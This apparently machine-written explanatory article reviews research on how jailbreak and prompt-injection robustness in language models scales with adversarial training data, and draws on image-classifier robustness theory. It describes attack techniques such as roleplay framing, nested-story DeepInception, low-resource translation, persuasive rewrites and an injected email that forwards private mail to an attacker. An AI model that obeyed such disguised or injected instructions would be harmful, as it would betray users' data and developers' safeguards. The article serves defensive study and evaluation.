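# How language model robustness changes with the amount of adversarial training data

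## How adversarial safety training works and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine learning model harder to fool. Developers gather inputs on which the model fails, pair them with the behaviour they wanted instead, and train the model on the pairs. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, these inputs are mostly prompts worded to make the model give help its developer has forbidden or obey a person it should ignore. Researchers call these inputs adversarial examples, and they call a model robust to the extent that it withstands them. People write attacks slowly, so developers now have other models write many of the training examples. Each further batch takes money and computing time, and several groups have tried to measure how much it improves robustness.

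### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a book club's assistant has been trained never to give away the end of a novel, so it refuses when a user asks who the murderer is. The user then gets the answer by asking the assistant to play a retired librarian reminiscing about the last chapter.

A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions from a source with no authority to give them. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize their email, and one message tells it to write a poem instead. If the assistant writes the poem, the injection has worked. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe the version that concerns Google DeepMind, in which the message tells the assistant to forward the user's private email to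 the attacker. They say the attack works because current models do not cleanly separate instructions they should follow from data they should only process.

Laboratories define "prompt injection" differently. Shi and colleagues treat a jailbreak as one type of "direct" prompt injection, because the user types it, and reserve "indirect" for text planted in outside data. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, an OpenAI paper, keep jailbreaks separate and use "direct" for a user's attempt to override higher-ranking instructions from the developer. Prompt injection figures from different papers may therefore cover different attacks.

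### The training pipeline

To train a model to resist attacks, developers first need examples of them. For *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and elsewhere collected examples from logs of real chatbot conversations. They kept about 16,850 prompts that drew harmful answers from a lightly safety-trained model, read some 200 of them, and defined 35 tactics, such as opening with a disclaimer. They then used GPT-4 to find these and new tactics in the remaining prompts. It identified about 105,000 instances, which the researchers grouped into 5,700 clusters.

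The next step is synthetic amplification, which uses models or programs to turn a few attacks into many training examples. GPT-4 wrote 50,050 plain (undisguised) harmful prompts. GPT-4 and a second model, Mixtral, then rewrote them, using two to seven randomly drawn tactics each time. Two filters removed rewrites that were off topic or no longer harmful, leaving 82,728 jailbreaks. Shi and colleagues instead used three search algorithms to find injections that worked against Gemini, then used those as seeds for another generator, which produced many thousands more.

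Every attack then needs a correct response or a rule for scoring responses. For the jailbreaks in *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, GPT-3.5 wrote refusals to the plain requests, and the researchers attached the same refusals to the disguised versions. For an injection, the correct response is the summary the user legitimately asked for rather than a refusal. Shi and colleagues produced such responses by adding a warning to the prompt, keeping the responses in which the attack failed, and running a classifier to remove any that still followed the attacker's instructions.

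There are two ways to train a model on this material. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the model's parameters to make a given target response to each input more probable, so it requires a good written response to every attack. Reinforcement learning (RL) lets the model produce its own responses, scores them, and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. It requires attacks and a scoring rule, but no written responses. Wallace and colleagues' scoring rule rewards the defending model for resisting an injection and also for completing the user's original task, since a model could otherwise earn its reward by doing nothing. Shi and colleagues used SFT and RL together.

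Developers rarely train on attacks alone. In *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, researchers mixed 200,000 safety examples with 300,000 examples of ordinary instruction-following, and half of the safety examples were harmless requests. Some of these were adversarial benign prompts, which are harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. They are included to counter over-refusal, where a model refuses requests it should answer. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, for two passes over the whole mixture.

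After training, the developers attack the model again, and the result depends on whether they reuse old attacks or search for new ones. Shi and colleagues first replayed 1,799 prompts containing injections that they had optimised against Gemini 2.0. These succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5. The newer model differed in other ways too, so adversarial training may not account for the whole drop. They then ran their search algorithms against Gemini 2.5 itself, as would an adaptive attacker, who adjusts the attack to the defence. In a scenario built on calendar events, one algorithm reached a success rate of 94.6%, compared with 100% on the older model. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the newer model's robustness without the second test.

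New attacks that succeed can be added to the training data. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) did this in rounds in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. In each round, they added 200 new attacks to a pool, then trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the attacked and clean data. Wallace and colleagues went further and trained an attacking model at the same time as the defending models, reasoning that fixed collections of attacks are small and models quickly overfit to the patterns in them.

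### What an attack success rate measures

Researchers usually measure robustness by the attack success rate (ASR). Despite its name, ASR is normally the share of goals the attacker achieves, not the share of attempts that succeed, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. A researcher takes a list of harmful requests, makes one or more attempts at each, and counts the requests on which the attacker succeeded. The way attempts are combined varies between papers and sometimes within one. In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues report the share of cases in which at least one attack works, and in another they report the average over attempts. Howe and colleagues count only items that the model handled correctly before the attack, so that mistakes it already made are not counted as successful attacks.

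An ASR therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing the attack, the attack budget (the attempts, optimisation steps or compute an attacker may use on one target) and the judge (the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as a success). For example, in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on 50 harmful requests against three small open models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, and scored the results with three judges. The first counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences, and the third was a larger Qwen3 model instructed to check whether an answer was specific and convincing.

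One of the attacks translated each request into languages with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. It succeeded on 96.0% of requests according to the first judge, 62.7% according to the second and 2.7% according to the third. It ranked first among the eight attacks under two of the judges and last under the other. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or giving any useful help. No single judge is always the strictest. An attack called DeepInception, which places the request inside nested science fiction stories, scored zero with the classifier and 37.3% with the Qwen3 judge.

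The budget can also change which attack ranks higher. On Vicuna, with the Qwen3 judge throughout, an attack that repeatedly rephrases the request beat DeepInception by 64% to 32% when it ran five separate searches of up to five rounds and DeepInception got one response per request. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed DeepInception five responses and cut the rephrasing attack to one search, DeepInception led by 66% to 16%. This also altered the structure of the search, so the budget alone may not explain the reversal. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) isolated the budget's effect better. With the model and judge fixed, one attack led another by 60.5% to 43.5% at five calls to the target but trailed it by 91.5% to 96.0% at a hundred.

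Nguyen and colleagues used few requests and small models, did not repeat the whole experiment, and claim no statistical significance. Chance could explain some of their smaller differences, but it is very unlikely to explain the gap between 144 successes in 150 according to one judge and 4 in 150 according to another. Readers also need to know more than the attack's name, the budget and the judge. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, cite earlier evidence that the system prompt and the chat template also change the ASR materially, and argue for reporting the spread of results across variants of a single attack.

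Judges create a subtler problem for anyone comparing a model before and after training. If the true success rate is α, a judge with true positive rate TPR and false positive rate FPR will report on average

TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail on half of the attacks, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The judge's mix of false positives and false negatives differs between the systems, so the measured failure rate is 60% for one and 46% for the other. Adversarial training changes how a model words its refusals and partial answers, so a judge's error rates may well differ between the untrained model and the trained one. Some of an apparent gain in robustness could come from that difference.

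### Repeated attempts

Suppose one attempt at a request succeeds with probability p. Then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 1%, the formula gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. If training cuts p to 0.1%, that chance falls to 9.5%. This is a large gain against an attacker who stops at 100 attempts, but one who makes 1,000 still has a 63% chance. Chouldechova and colleagues used the formula to critique a published comparison in which one method could choose from 392 responses per request and the other had only one. If each response had a 1% chance of success, the first method would succeed on a request 98% of the time.

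The formula assumes that attempts are independent and all have the same chance of success, but real requests differ in difficulty. If one request in ten succeeds on 10% of attempts and the others never succeed, the average chance is 1%, but the ASR after 100 attempts is about 10%, not the 63% the formula gives. Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect of such differences in Llama 2. As they raised the randomness of its sampling, the single-attempt ASR stayed near 20% over most of the range, but more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one, and the share that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose.

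Attempts are not independent when the attacker learns from each refusal. Later attempts are then more likely to succeed, so the formula understates the risk. The judge's errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes would, if its errors were independent, count about 39.5% of requests as successful attacks after 50 tries, even if the model never complied. In their own test, repeating each unaltered request 100 times raised Llama 2's measured attack success rate from zero to between 50% and 100%, depending on the judge.

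### Two senses of diminishing returns

Suppose a developer trains on 1,000 adversarial examples, then 10,000, 100,000 and a million, and the attack success rate (ASR) is 40%, 20%, 10% and 5%. Each tenfold increase in data lowers the ASR by fewer percentage points, first 20, then 10, then 5. The number of extra examples needed per point rises much faster than the gains shrink, because the first 20 points took 9,000 extra examples and the last 5 took 900,000. But each tenfold increase still removes half of the remaining successful attacks. Returns therefore diminish in this series if they are measured in percentage points, but not if they are measured as the fraction of remaining successes removed.

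A power law describes the series:

ASR = c·n^(−a),

where n is the number of examples, c sets the level and a sets the steepness. A tenfold increase in n must halve the ASR, so 10^(−a) = 1/2 and a = 0.30. On a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes the points lie on a straight line. With the ASR written as a fraction, c is 3.2, which would mean an ASR of 320% after a single example, so the law can hold only over a limited range. If it continued upwards, an ASR of 1% would take roughly 210 million examples.

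A floor, a level below which more examples of the same sort do not help, changes the outlook:

ASR = f + c·n^(−a).

The table compares the original series with one that also starts at 40% but has a floor f of 4%. The last column shows the original series for an attacker with ten attempts, assuming that all requests are equally hard and the attempts are independent.

| Training examples | One attempt, no floor | One attempt, floor of 4% | Ten attempts, no floor |
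|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 40% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 20% | 22% | 89% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 13% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | 8.5% | 40% |

With the floor, successive tenfold increases in data remove 45%, 41% and 35% of the remaining successes, so proportional returns also diminish, and no amount of data takes the ASR below 4%. The two curves are hard to tell apart early on, because 20% and 22% differ by only one request in a test of 50. A floor may reflect a real weakness, such as a kind of attack missing from the training data, or it may come from the measurement. Wallace and colleagues note that label noise and ambiguous cases in their evaluations sometimes keep any model from a perfect score.

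The pattern is different again in the last column, where the ASR falls by 10 points, then 24, then 25. Here the same training appears to have increasing returns in percentage points. The shape of a curve of ASR against data depends partly on the attack budget used to measure the ASR.

### What "more data" can mean

The n in these formulas is also ambiguous, because people use "more data" to mean an increase in any of at least five quantities. The most obvious is the number of unique examples. The dataset from *WILDTEAMING at Scale* has 262,000 pairs of prompts and responses, but only 82,728 of them are jailbreaks that disguise harmful requests, and these are reworked from 50,050 plain ones. A second quantity is the number of kinds of attack. Another 10,000 prompts composed from the same 5,700 clusters of tactics would add examples but no new tactics. A third is the number of passes over the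 data, which adds training but no examples. The team trained the model for two passes over a mixture of 500,000 items, so it processed a million items in total, counting repeats.

The amount of adversarial data can also be measured as a share of the training mixture. Safety examples made up 40% of those 500,000 items, and the jailbreaks among them made up 10%. Doubling the ordinary data would lower both shares without removing any attacks. Finally, the amount can be measured by the compute spent on finding attacks. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* estimates that GCG, a search method that uses the model's gradients to optimise a string of tokens, would need about 15 hours on one A100 processor to produce 30 candidates for a single request. Having a language model rewrite the request takes far less compute. Wallace and colleagues, by contrast, trained their attacking model with roughly as much compute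 as OpenAI uses for the RL stage of a recent production model, which a count of training examples would not show.

Experiments often change several of these at once. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* held the ordinary data at 150,000 examples and increased the safety data from zero to as many as 60,000. This increased the number of unique safety examples, their share of the data (from zero to more than a quarter), and the total amount of training. The resulting curve alone doesn't show which of the three lowered the ASR.

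## What theory and image classifiers suggested about the need for data

Much of the early work on data and robustness used image classifiers, models that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. The usual attack changes every pixel by an amount too small for most people to notice. A common test is CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The attacker can usually change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range. Papers normally report robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, the share of test images that a model still labels correctly under attack.

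In 2018 one of the best adversarially trained classifiers labelled about 87% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly but only 47% of attacked ones. Yet it labelled almost all of its training images correctly even under attack. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) suggested that the training set was large enough for accuracy but too small for robustness, and proved that this happens in a mathematical model.

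### The Gaussian model

Each example in the model is a list of d numbers, x, with a label y that is +1 or −1 with equal probability:

x = yθ + σg.

Here θ is a fixed list of d numbers that the learner does not know, and g is noise drawn from a standard normal distribution. The entries of θ have a typical size of 1. The noise level σ is a small constant times d^(1/4), so in high dimensions the noise in any single entry is much larger than the signal. A classifier can still do well by combining weak evidence from all d entries.

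One training example is enough for ordinary accuracy. The learner sets w = yx and labels a new example x′ by the sign of the sum of w_i·x′_i. The signal contributes about d to this sum, with the sign of the correct label. The noise contributes a random amount, typically about σ²√d, which is a small fraction of d. Schmidt and colleagues prove that the error is at most 1% with high probability.

Now let an attacker change every entry of x′ by up to ε. The attacker can shift the sum by ε times the total absolute size of the entries of w. With one training example, those entries are mostly noise of size σ, so the shift is roughly εσd, which exceeds the signal once εσ is greater than about 1. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in w to σ/√n. The attack then fails if n is larger than about ε²σ², which is a constant times

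ε²√d.

This many examples reduce the robust error to 1% if ε is at most 1/4. For a fixed ε, increasing the dimension a hundredfold therefore multiplies the number of examples needed for robustness by ten, while one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, every algorithm has a robust error of almost 1/2, which is about as bad as guessing. In their proof, the attacker uses the training examples to form a best estimate of θ. Given only those examples, the two classes look like identical clouds of points, one centred on the estimate and the other on its negative. The attacker subtracts the estimate from positive examples and adds it to negative ones, which centres both clouds on zero, so no classifier can tell them apart. The attacker can do this if no entry of the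 estimate is larger than ε in size. With few examples, every entry is close enough to zero to meet this limit. More data moves the estimate away from zero until the attacker can no longer cancel it.

The theorem averages over randomly drawn values of θ, so an algorithm with prior knowledge of the right θ could need fewer examples. The gap also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every entry of x is exactly +1 or −1. Rounding the entries before classifying undoes any attack that moves each one by less than 1, so one example is again enough for robustness. Schmidt and colleagues found that a rounding layer also greatly reduced the data needed for robustness on MNIST, a set of nearly black-and-white handwritten digits, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

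They also trained networks on increasingly large subsets of real image datasets. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographed house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. This is consistent with the theory's prediction that robustness requires more data, but it does not test the √d rate.

### Robust overfitting

Training for longer on the same images may not make up for a training set that is too small. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that it eventually makes a classifier less robust. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on images that they attacked afresh at every pass. Its error on attacked test images fell to 43.2% shortly after the hundredth pass, then rose to 51.4% over the remaining passes, even though its error on attacked training images kept falling. They call this robust overfitting.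 It was worse on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, where further training of a publicly released model raised its error on attacked test images from 62.7% to 85.5%.

Ordinary classifiers usually don't behave this way, and Rice and colleagues say existing theory does not fully explain why robust ones do. A plausible explanation is that the network learns to withstand changes to the images it repeatedly trains on by using details that other images lack. Training on new images should prevent this, unlike training on new attacks on the same images.

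Their experiments on remedies fit that account. With a smaller network, stopping training early gave a robust error of 46.9%. Masking out patches of the training images or blending pairs of them did no better. Adding 500,000 new images removed most of the overfitting, although the test error then fluctuated widely from pass to pass. Combining the new images with early stopping lowered the error to 40.2%, the only clear improvement over early stopping alone. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) later reported that altering the training images in such ways can help significantly when researchers also average the network's parameters over the course of training.

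### Unlabelled and generated images

The 500,000 extra images came from Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They used one classifier to pick out 50,000 likely images for each CIFAR-10 class from a collection of 80 million small pictures, and a second, non-robust classifier to label them. They then trained a new network adversarially on these images and the original CIFAR-10 training images. Adding the extra images to adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 55.4% to 62.5%. The images improved robustness only in combination with adversarial training. Ordinary training with the same images gave 96.4% accuracy on clean images and zero robust accuracy.

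Extra training images helped almost as much without correct labels as with them. On SVHN, adding 531,000 images with machine-made labels raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0%, while adding the same images with their true labels raised it to 86.4%. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports that unlabelled images gave over 95% of the gain from the same number of labelled ones.

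The first extra images appear to have helped most. Carmon and colleagues got about half of the gain from 100,000 images, though they warn that they may not have tuned each run equally well. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that going from 200,000 to 500,000 extra images added 1.83 percentage points, and going on to a million added nothing. A million good images might still have helped, because the images were ranked by how likely they were to belong to a CIFAR-10 class, and quality fell as the researchers took more of them. Carmon and colleagues also calculated the effect of irrelevant images in the Gaussian model. If only half the extra examples are relevant, the learner needs twice as many relevant ones, and so four times as many in total.

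Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, asked whether the extra images had to come from outside the original training set. They trained an image generator on only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, labelled its output with a non-robust classifier, and combined the generated images with the originals for adversarial training. Robust accuracy reached 66.10%. The previous best result without outside data was 57.14%, from a method that reached 65.87% with real outside images.

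Even very poor images helped a little. Gowal and colleagues fitted a simple normal distribution to each class and drew a million blurry samples from these distributions. Training on batches of 80% real images and 20% blurry samples improved robust accuracy by 0.93 points, but robustness dropped when blurry samples made up more than half of each batch. They argue that extra images must differ from the originals while still resembling real data. Cropping or masking an existing image produces an image too similar to those the network has already seen.

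### Scaling laws and a projected ceiling

Better generators and more images continued to raise the record. By 2023 a method from Wang and colleagues had reached 70.69%, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. To find out how far this could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on sets of 5 million to 100 million generated images. They used seven generator settings of varying quality and, with rare exceptions, showed each image to a network only once, so that a larger dataset meant more unique images. One of their fitted laws is

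loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and the loss combines performance on clean and attacked images. This is a power law with a floor E. Both E and B depend on how closely the generated images match real ones. For one of their best generators the fitted floor was 0.56, compared with 0.48 for a hypothetical perfect one. More images from an imperfect generator therefore cannot make up for all of its defects.

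The laws also implied that Wang and colleagues' network was too large for the amount of data it received. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by using the same compute to train a smaller network, with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, on more images. It reached 71.59%, about one percentage point higher than Wang and colleagues' network. Their largest run processed 500 million images, counting repeats, and set a record of 73.71%.

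Further progress seemed to require far more compute. Training the best network had taken somewhat more than 10^21 arithmetic operations, and human-level robustness was projected to take about 10^30. Even with unlimited compute and perfect data, projected robustness levelled off near 90%.

That ceiling seems to come partly from the test itself. Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network, and they also got many wrong. Assuming people would correctly label every image the network got right, average human accuracy on the full test would be 90.46%. The attack had changed some pictures so much that they clearly showed a different animal or vehicle. With GPT-4 as a fourth judge, the team classed 727 of the images as invalid because the original label no longer fitted. The human figure is strikingly close to the projected ceiling, but three insiders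 are a small sample, and the projection extends far beyond any network the team trained.

### General training data in 36 vision models

These experiments increased the amount of data used in adversarial training. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, looked instead at general training data. They took 36 existing vision models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, and tested them on colour changes, overlaid geometric patterns, artistic renditions and other visible alterations. The abstract says that ten times the data reduces ASR "on average by 3.2%". The fitted equation shows that this means percentage points:

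ASR = 55.53 − 3.16·log₁₀(number of training images).

The equation gives an ASR of 36.3% for a model trained on 1.2 million images and 33.2% for one trained on ten times as many. A relative reduction of 3.2% would have lowered the ASR only to 35.2%.

Even this small effect may be due more to model size than to data, because larger models in the sample had usually trained on more images. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, a tenfold increase in data lowered ASR by only 0.46 points, compared with 12.53 points for a tenfold increase in parameters. Data quality also varied. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, had an ASR of 10.3% after training on 142 million carefully selected images, while models trained on about 155 times as many did slightly worse. The 36 models also differed in architecture and training method, so none of these slopes isolates the effect of data.

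The study therefore does not estimate the effect of using ten times as many adversarial examples. Its attacks were also milder in one respect, because they did not search for each model's weaknesses. That may be why general training data appeared to help slightly in this study, while Carmon and colleagues' ordinary training on extra images left no robustness against attacks that did search for them.

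### What carries over to language models

The broad prediction that robustness needs more data than accuracy could well hold for language. A model may learn to refuse ordinary harmful requests from many weak cues, such as particular words or a blunt tone, and a jailbreak can change many of these at once. A training set large enough for plain requests would then be too small for disguised ones. The ε²√d formula may not apply to language, because it assumes an attacker who makes small numerical changes to every part of the input, and Schmidt and colleagues left other kinds of change as an open question.

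Text is made of discrete tokens (words or parts of words), so an attacker cannot change a word by a small fraction. In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, discrete data removed the need for extra examples, but only because the attacker's changes were too small to turn one value into the other, so rounding could undo them. An attacker who writes prompts can replace any word or rewrite the whole request, so rounding offers no comparable protection.

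Text also has no agreed limit on changes like the 8/255 limit for pixels. The pixel limit defines which attacks a classifier should withstand, and it usually ensures that the correct label stays the same. A rewritten request may no longer ask for anything harmful, so *WILDTEAMING at Scale* had to filter its jailbreaks. Bartoldson and colleagues found invalid examples even under a strict pixel limit. The problem could easily be worse for prompts, and invalid prompts would keep the measured ASR from falling below a certain level.

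Robust overfitting is harder to predict in language models. Image classifiers overfit even when researchers compute new attacks at every pass through the data, so a fixed collection of jailbreaks should be at least as easy to overfit. But the image classifiers overfitted after about a hundred passes, and *WILDTEAMING at Scale* used only two. The lesson about variety seems safer to apply to language models. New images helped, while small alterations of old ones mostly did not, which would favour new kinds of attack over light rewordings of existing ones.

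The image scaling laws also assume that test attacks follow the same rules as training attacks. Zimmerli and colleagues broke this assumption in a small experiment, training three classifiers on sets in which half of the images had geometric patterns laid over them. The classifiers learned to handle patterns with new shapes, sizes and rotations, but not new colours. Researchers can list the colours a pattern might have, but no one has a complete list of the ways to word a jailbreak, so a curve fitted to known tactics may not describe what happens when an attacker finds a new one. Gowal and colleagues' success with generated images is encouraging for synthetic amplification, but their generator only had to produce images like the photographs in the test set. A jailbreak generator would have to produce tactics that may not resemble anything in its training data.

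## Adding more examples to a fixed safety training set

The simplest way to measure how much adding safety data helps is to keep the kind of attack fixed, train copies of one model on different numbers of examples, and give every copy the same test. The results of such experiments appear to conflict. In some, a few hundred or a thousand examples seemed to be enough, while in another the attack success rate was still falling at 200,000 examples.

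### The first few hundred examples

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned each of three early open models (LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B) on 20,000 general instructions from the public Alpaca dataset, plus between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. The safety examples began as questions that people had asked to draw harmful answers from an earlier chatbot. GPT-3.5 reworded the questions as instructions and wrote safe responses, mostly refusals, which the researchers then checked.

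The tests were direct requests, including 100 malicious instructions and 178 that called for hateful text. A second model, trained on human ratings, scored how harmful each response was. Without any safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe responses to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions. Average harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and Bianchi and colleagues concluded that 500 to 1,000 (between 2% and 5% of the training mixture) were enough to reduce it substantially. The other two models behaved similarly. Performance on general benchmarks did not drop, but the model trained with 2,000 safety examples often refused harmless prompts that sounded dangerous.

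"Enough" is a loose standard here because an average harmfulness score does not show what share of the requests still succeeded, and on some tests improvement continued past 1,000 examples. The model complied less and less with instructions containing dangerous physical advice as the researchers added safety data. The researchers did not test jailbreaks, and they expected expert attackers to find some that worked.

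### How WildJailbreak was made

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* studies much larger amounts of data and includes jailbreaks. Its dataset, WildJailbreak, has 262,000 pairs. Besides plain harmful prompts and jailbreaks, it contains 50,050 plain benign prompts and 78,706 adversarial benign ones.

GPT-4 wrote the plain harmful prompts, guided by five hand-picked examples for each of 13 risk categories, such as fraud and copyright violation. One filter removed near-duplicates, and a classifier removed prompts that posed no risk. The refusals warned the user about the request and suggested a legitimate alternative. For the harmless half, GPT-4 wrote prompts that share vocabulary with harmful ones, such as how to exterminate household pests, or that raise a sensitive subject innocently. The researchers disguised these prompts with the same tactics they used for the jailbreaks, and GPT-3.5 answered both the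 plain and disguised versions.

The researchers drew on only the 500 most common of the 5,700 clusters of tactics, which limits the variety of the jailbreaks. They also relied on the classifier to tell harmful disguised prompts from harmless ones. It agreed with human labels on only 81% of such prompts, so some of the training pairs probably contain the wrong response.

The test set uses the same 500 clusters and contains 2,000 jailbreaks and 250 adversarial benign prompts. The jailbreaks disguise requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Those requests do not appear in the training data, although the training data uses the same kinds of disguise. The researchers kept only jailbreaks that had worked on at least one of several existing models. They did not search for new weaknesses in the models they later trained, so the test involves no adaptive attacker.

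### From 2,000 to 200,000 safety items

For the main scaling experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on 150,000 general examples, from which they had removed refusals, and up to 60,000 items from WildJailbreak. They drew equally on its four parts, so a set of 2,000 items contains about 500 jailbreaks. They summarized the results in a combined score:

score = ½[(1 − ASR on harmful prompts) + (1 − refusal rate on benign prompts)].

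A model that refuses everything scores 50%, as does one that helps with everything, so a high score requires telling the two kinds of prompt apart.

The table gives the results from the paper's appendix. The first three columns of results come from the WildJailbreak test. The next column covers 159 plain requests from HarmBench, and the last covers 300 prompts made from "Do Anything Now" templates, which are well-known human-written jailbreaks.

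| Safety items | ASR, jailbreaks | Refusals, adversarial benign prompts | Combined score | ASR, plain requests | ASR, "Do Anything Now" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.5% | 0.4% | 63.6% | 69.2% | 74.7% |
| 2,000 | 9.5% | 8.8% | 90.9% | 6.9% | 33.7% |
| 4,000 | 11.1% | 4.4% | 92.3% | 7.5% | 33.0% |
| 10,000 | 6.0% | 3.6% | 95.2% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| 20,000 | 4.6% | 3.6% | 95.9% | 4.4% | 23.0% |
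| 30,000 | 4.2% | 4.0% | 95.9% | 2.5% | 19.3% |
| 40,000 | 4.5% | 2.4% | 96.6% | 4.4% | 12.3% |
| 50,000 | 3.2% | 3.2% | 96.8% | 3.1% | 13.7% |
| 60,000 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 97.3% | 2.5% | 14.3% |

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* states in its main text that it took up to 60,000 items to push the combined score above 95%, but the score on the jailbreak test had already passed 95% at 10,000. The larger figure may reflect slower progress on plain prompts. A score combining the attack success rate on plain requests with the refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, rises only from 92.8% with 2,000 items to 94.6% with 60,000.

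The combined score can also rise while robustness falls. Between 2,000 and 4,000 training items, the score rose from 90.9% to 92.3% because the model refused half as many harmless prompts, even though more jailbreaks succeeded (ASR rose from 9.5% to 11.1%). The rise in ASR may be chance. With 2,000 test prompts, a rate near 10% has a margin of error of about ±1.3 points, and a second training run on the same data might give a different result, so the overall trend is more reliable than any single step.

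In a second series, the researchers used 300,000 general examples and up to 200,000 safety items. The attack success rate on jailbreaks fell from 71.0% with no safety items to 4.3% with 20,000. It was 3.5% with 40,000, 2.5% with 80,000, 2.6% with 120,000, 1.9% with 160,000 and 1.7% with 200,000.

Adding examples lowers the attack success rate (ASR) by fewer percentage points as the training set grows. In one series, the first 2,000 examples lowered the ASR by 63 points, and the next 18,000 lowered it by 4.9 points. In the second series, going from 20,000 examples to 200,000 lowered it by 2.6 points.

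The gains from adding data do not clearly diminish as a fraction of the remaining successful attacks. Going from 2,000 items to 20,000 removed 52% of them, and going from 20,000 to 200,000 removed 60%. On logarithmic axes, the results for the eight non-zero sizes in the table lie fairly close to a straight line. This corresponds to a power law with an exponent a of about 0.40, so ten times the data removes about 60% of the remaining successes. If that trend continued, reaching an ASR of 1% would take roughly 750,000 items. The extrapolation could easily fail, because a floor of 1% or lower would be hard to detect in these results.

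Comparing the two series also helps separate the effect of the number of safety items from the effect of their share of the training data. Twenty thousand items made up 12% of the mixture in the first series and 6% in the second, but the ASR was almost the same, at 4.6% and 4.3%. With 40,000 items, it was 4.5% and 3.5%. Halving the share did not raise the ASR, so the number of items probably mattered more over this range. Neither series tested whether many more passes over the first 2,000 items would have worked as well as adding new ones.

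The other two tests gave differently shaped curves. On plain requests, the first 2,000 items cut successes from 110 to 11 out of 159, which fits what Bianchi and colleagues found with a similar amount of data. Another 58,000 items cut them to 4. There were too few successes left to measure a trend precisely.

On the "Do Anything Now" prompts, the ASR fell to 12.3% with 40,000 items but was 14.0% with 200,000 items in the second series. Under the power law for WildJailbreak's own jailbreaks, five times the data should have roughly halved it. The ASR seems instead to have reached a floor. These prompts differ more from the training jailbreaks than WildJailbreak's own test prompts do.

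### Experiments in which little data was enough

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many sub-networks called experts, and a router sends each token through only a few of them. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary safety training can train the router to avoid the experts that produce unsafe answers without correcting those experts. When the researchers forced such a model to use its original routing again, its resistance to jailbreaks fell by 38 to 46 percentage points.

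The RASA method looks for experts that are active more often when a jailbreak succeeds than when the model refuses the same request in plain form. It trains only those experts, about 10% to 15% of each layer, to refuse. It then trains the router to handle the jailbreak more like the plain request.

Researchers applied RASA to three instruction-tuned models: OLMoE (7 billion parameters), Qwen3 (30 billion) and Mixtral (47 billion). The main experiments, including the one on the amount of data, used OLMoE and Qwen3 and three attacks: FlipAttack, which scrambles the text of the request; DeepInception, which uses nested stories; and a method that rewrites the request persuasively. After training on any one of these attacks, both models resisted it on every held-out request. In most settings, training on 25% to 50% of the available jailbreaks worked about as well as training on all of them, though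 results for the persuasive attack fluctuated.

RASA's data selection may partly explain this. Before each of three rounds of training, it retests the jailbreaks and discards any that no longer work. Once the model has learned to resist one attack, RASA would discard most further samples of that attack.

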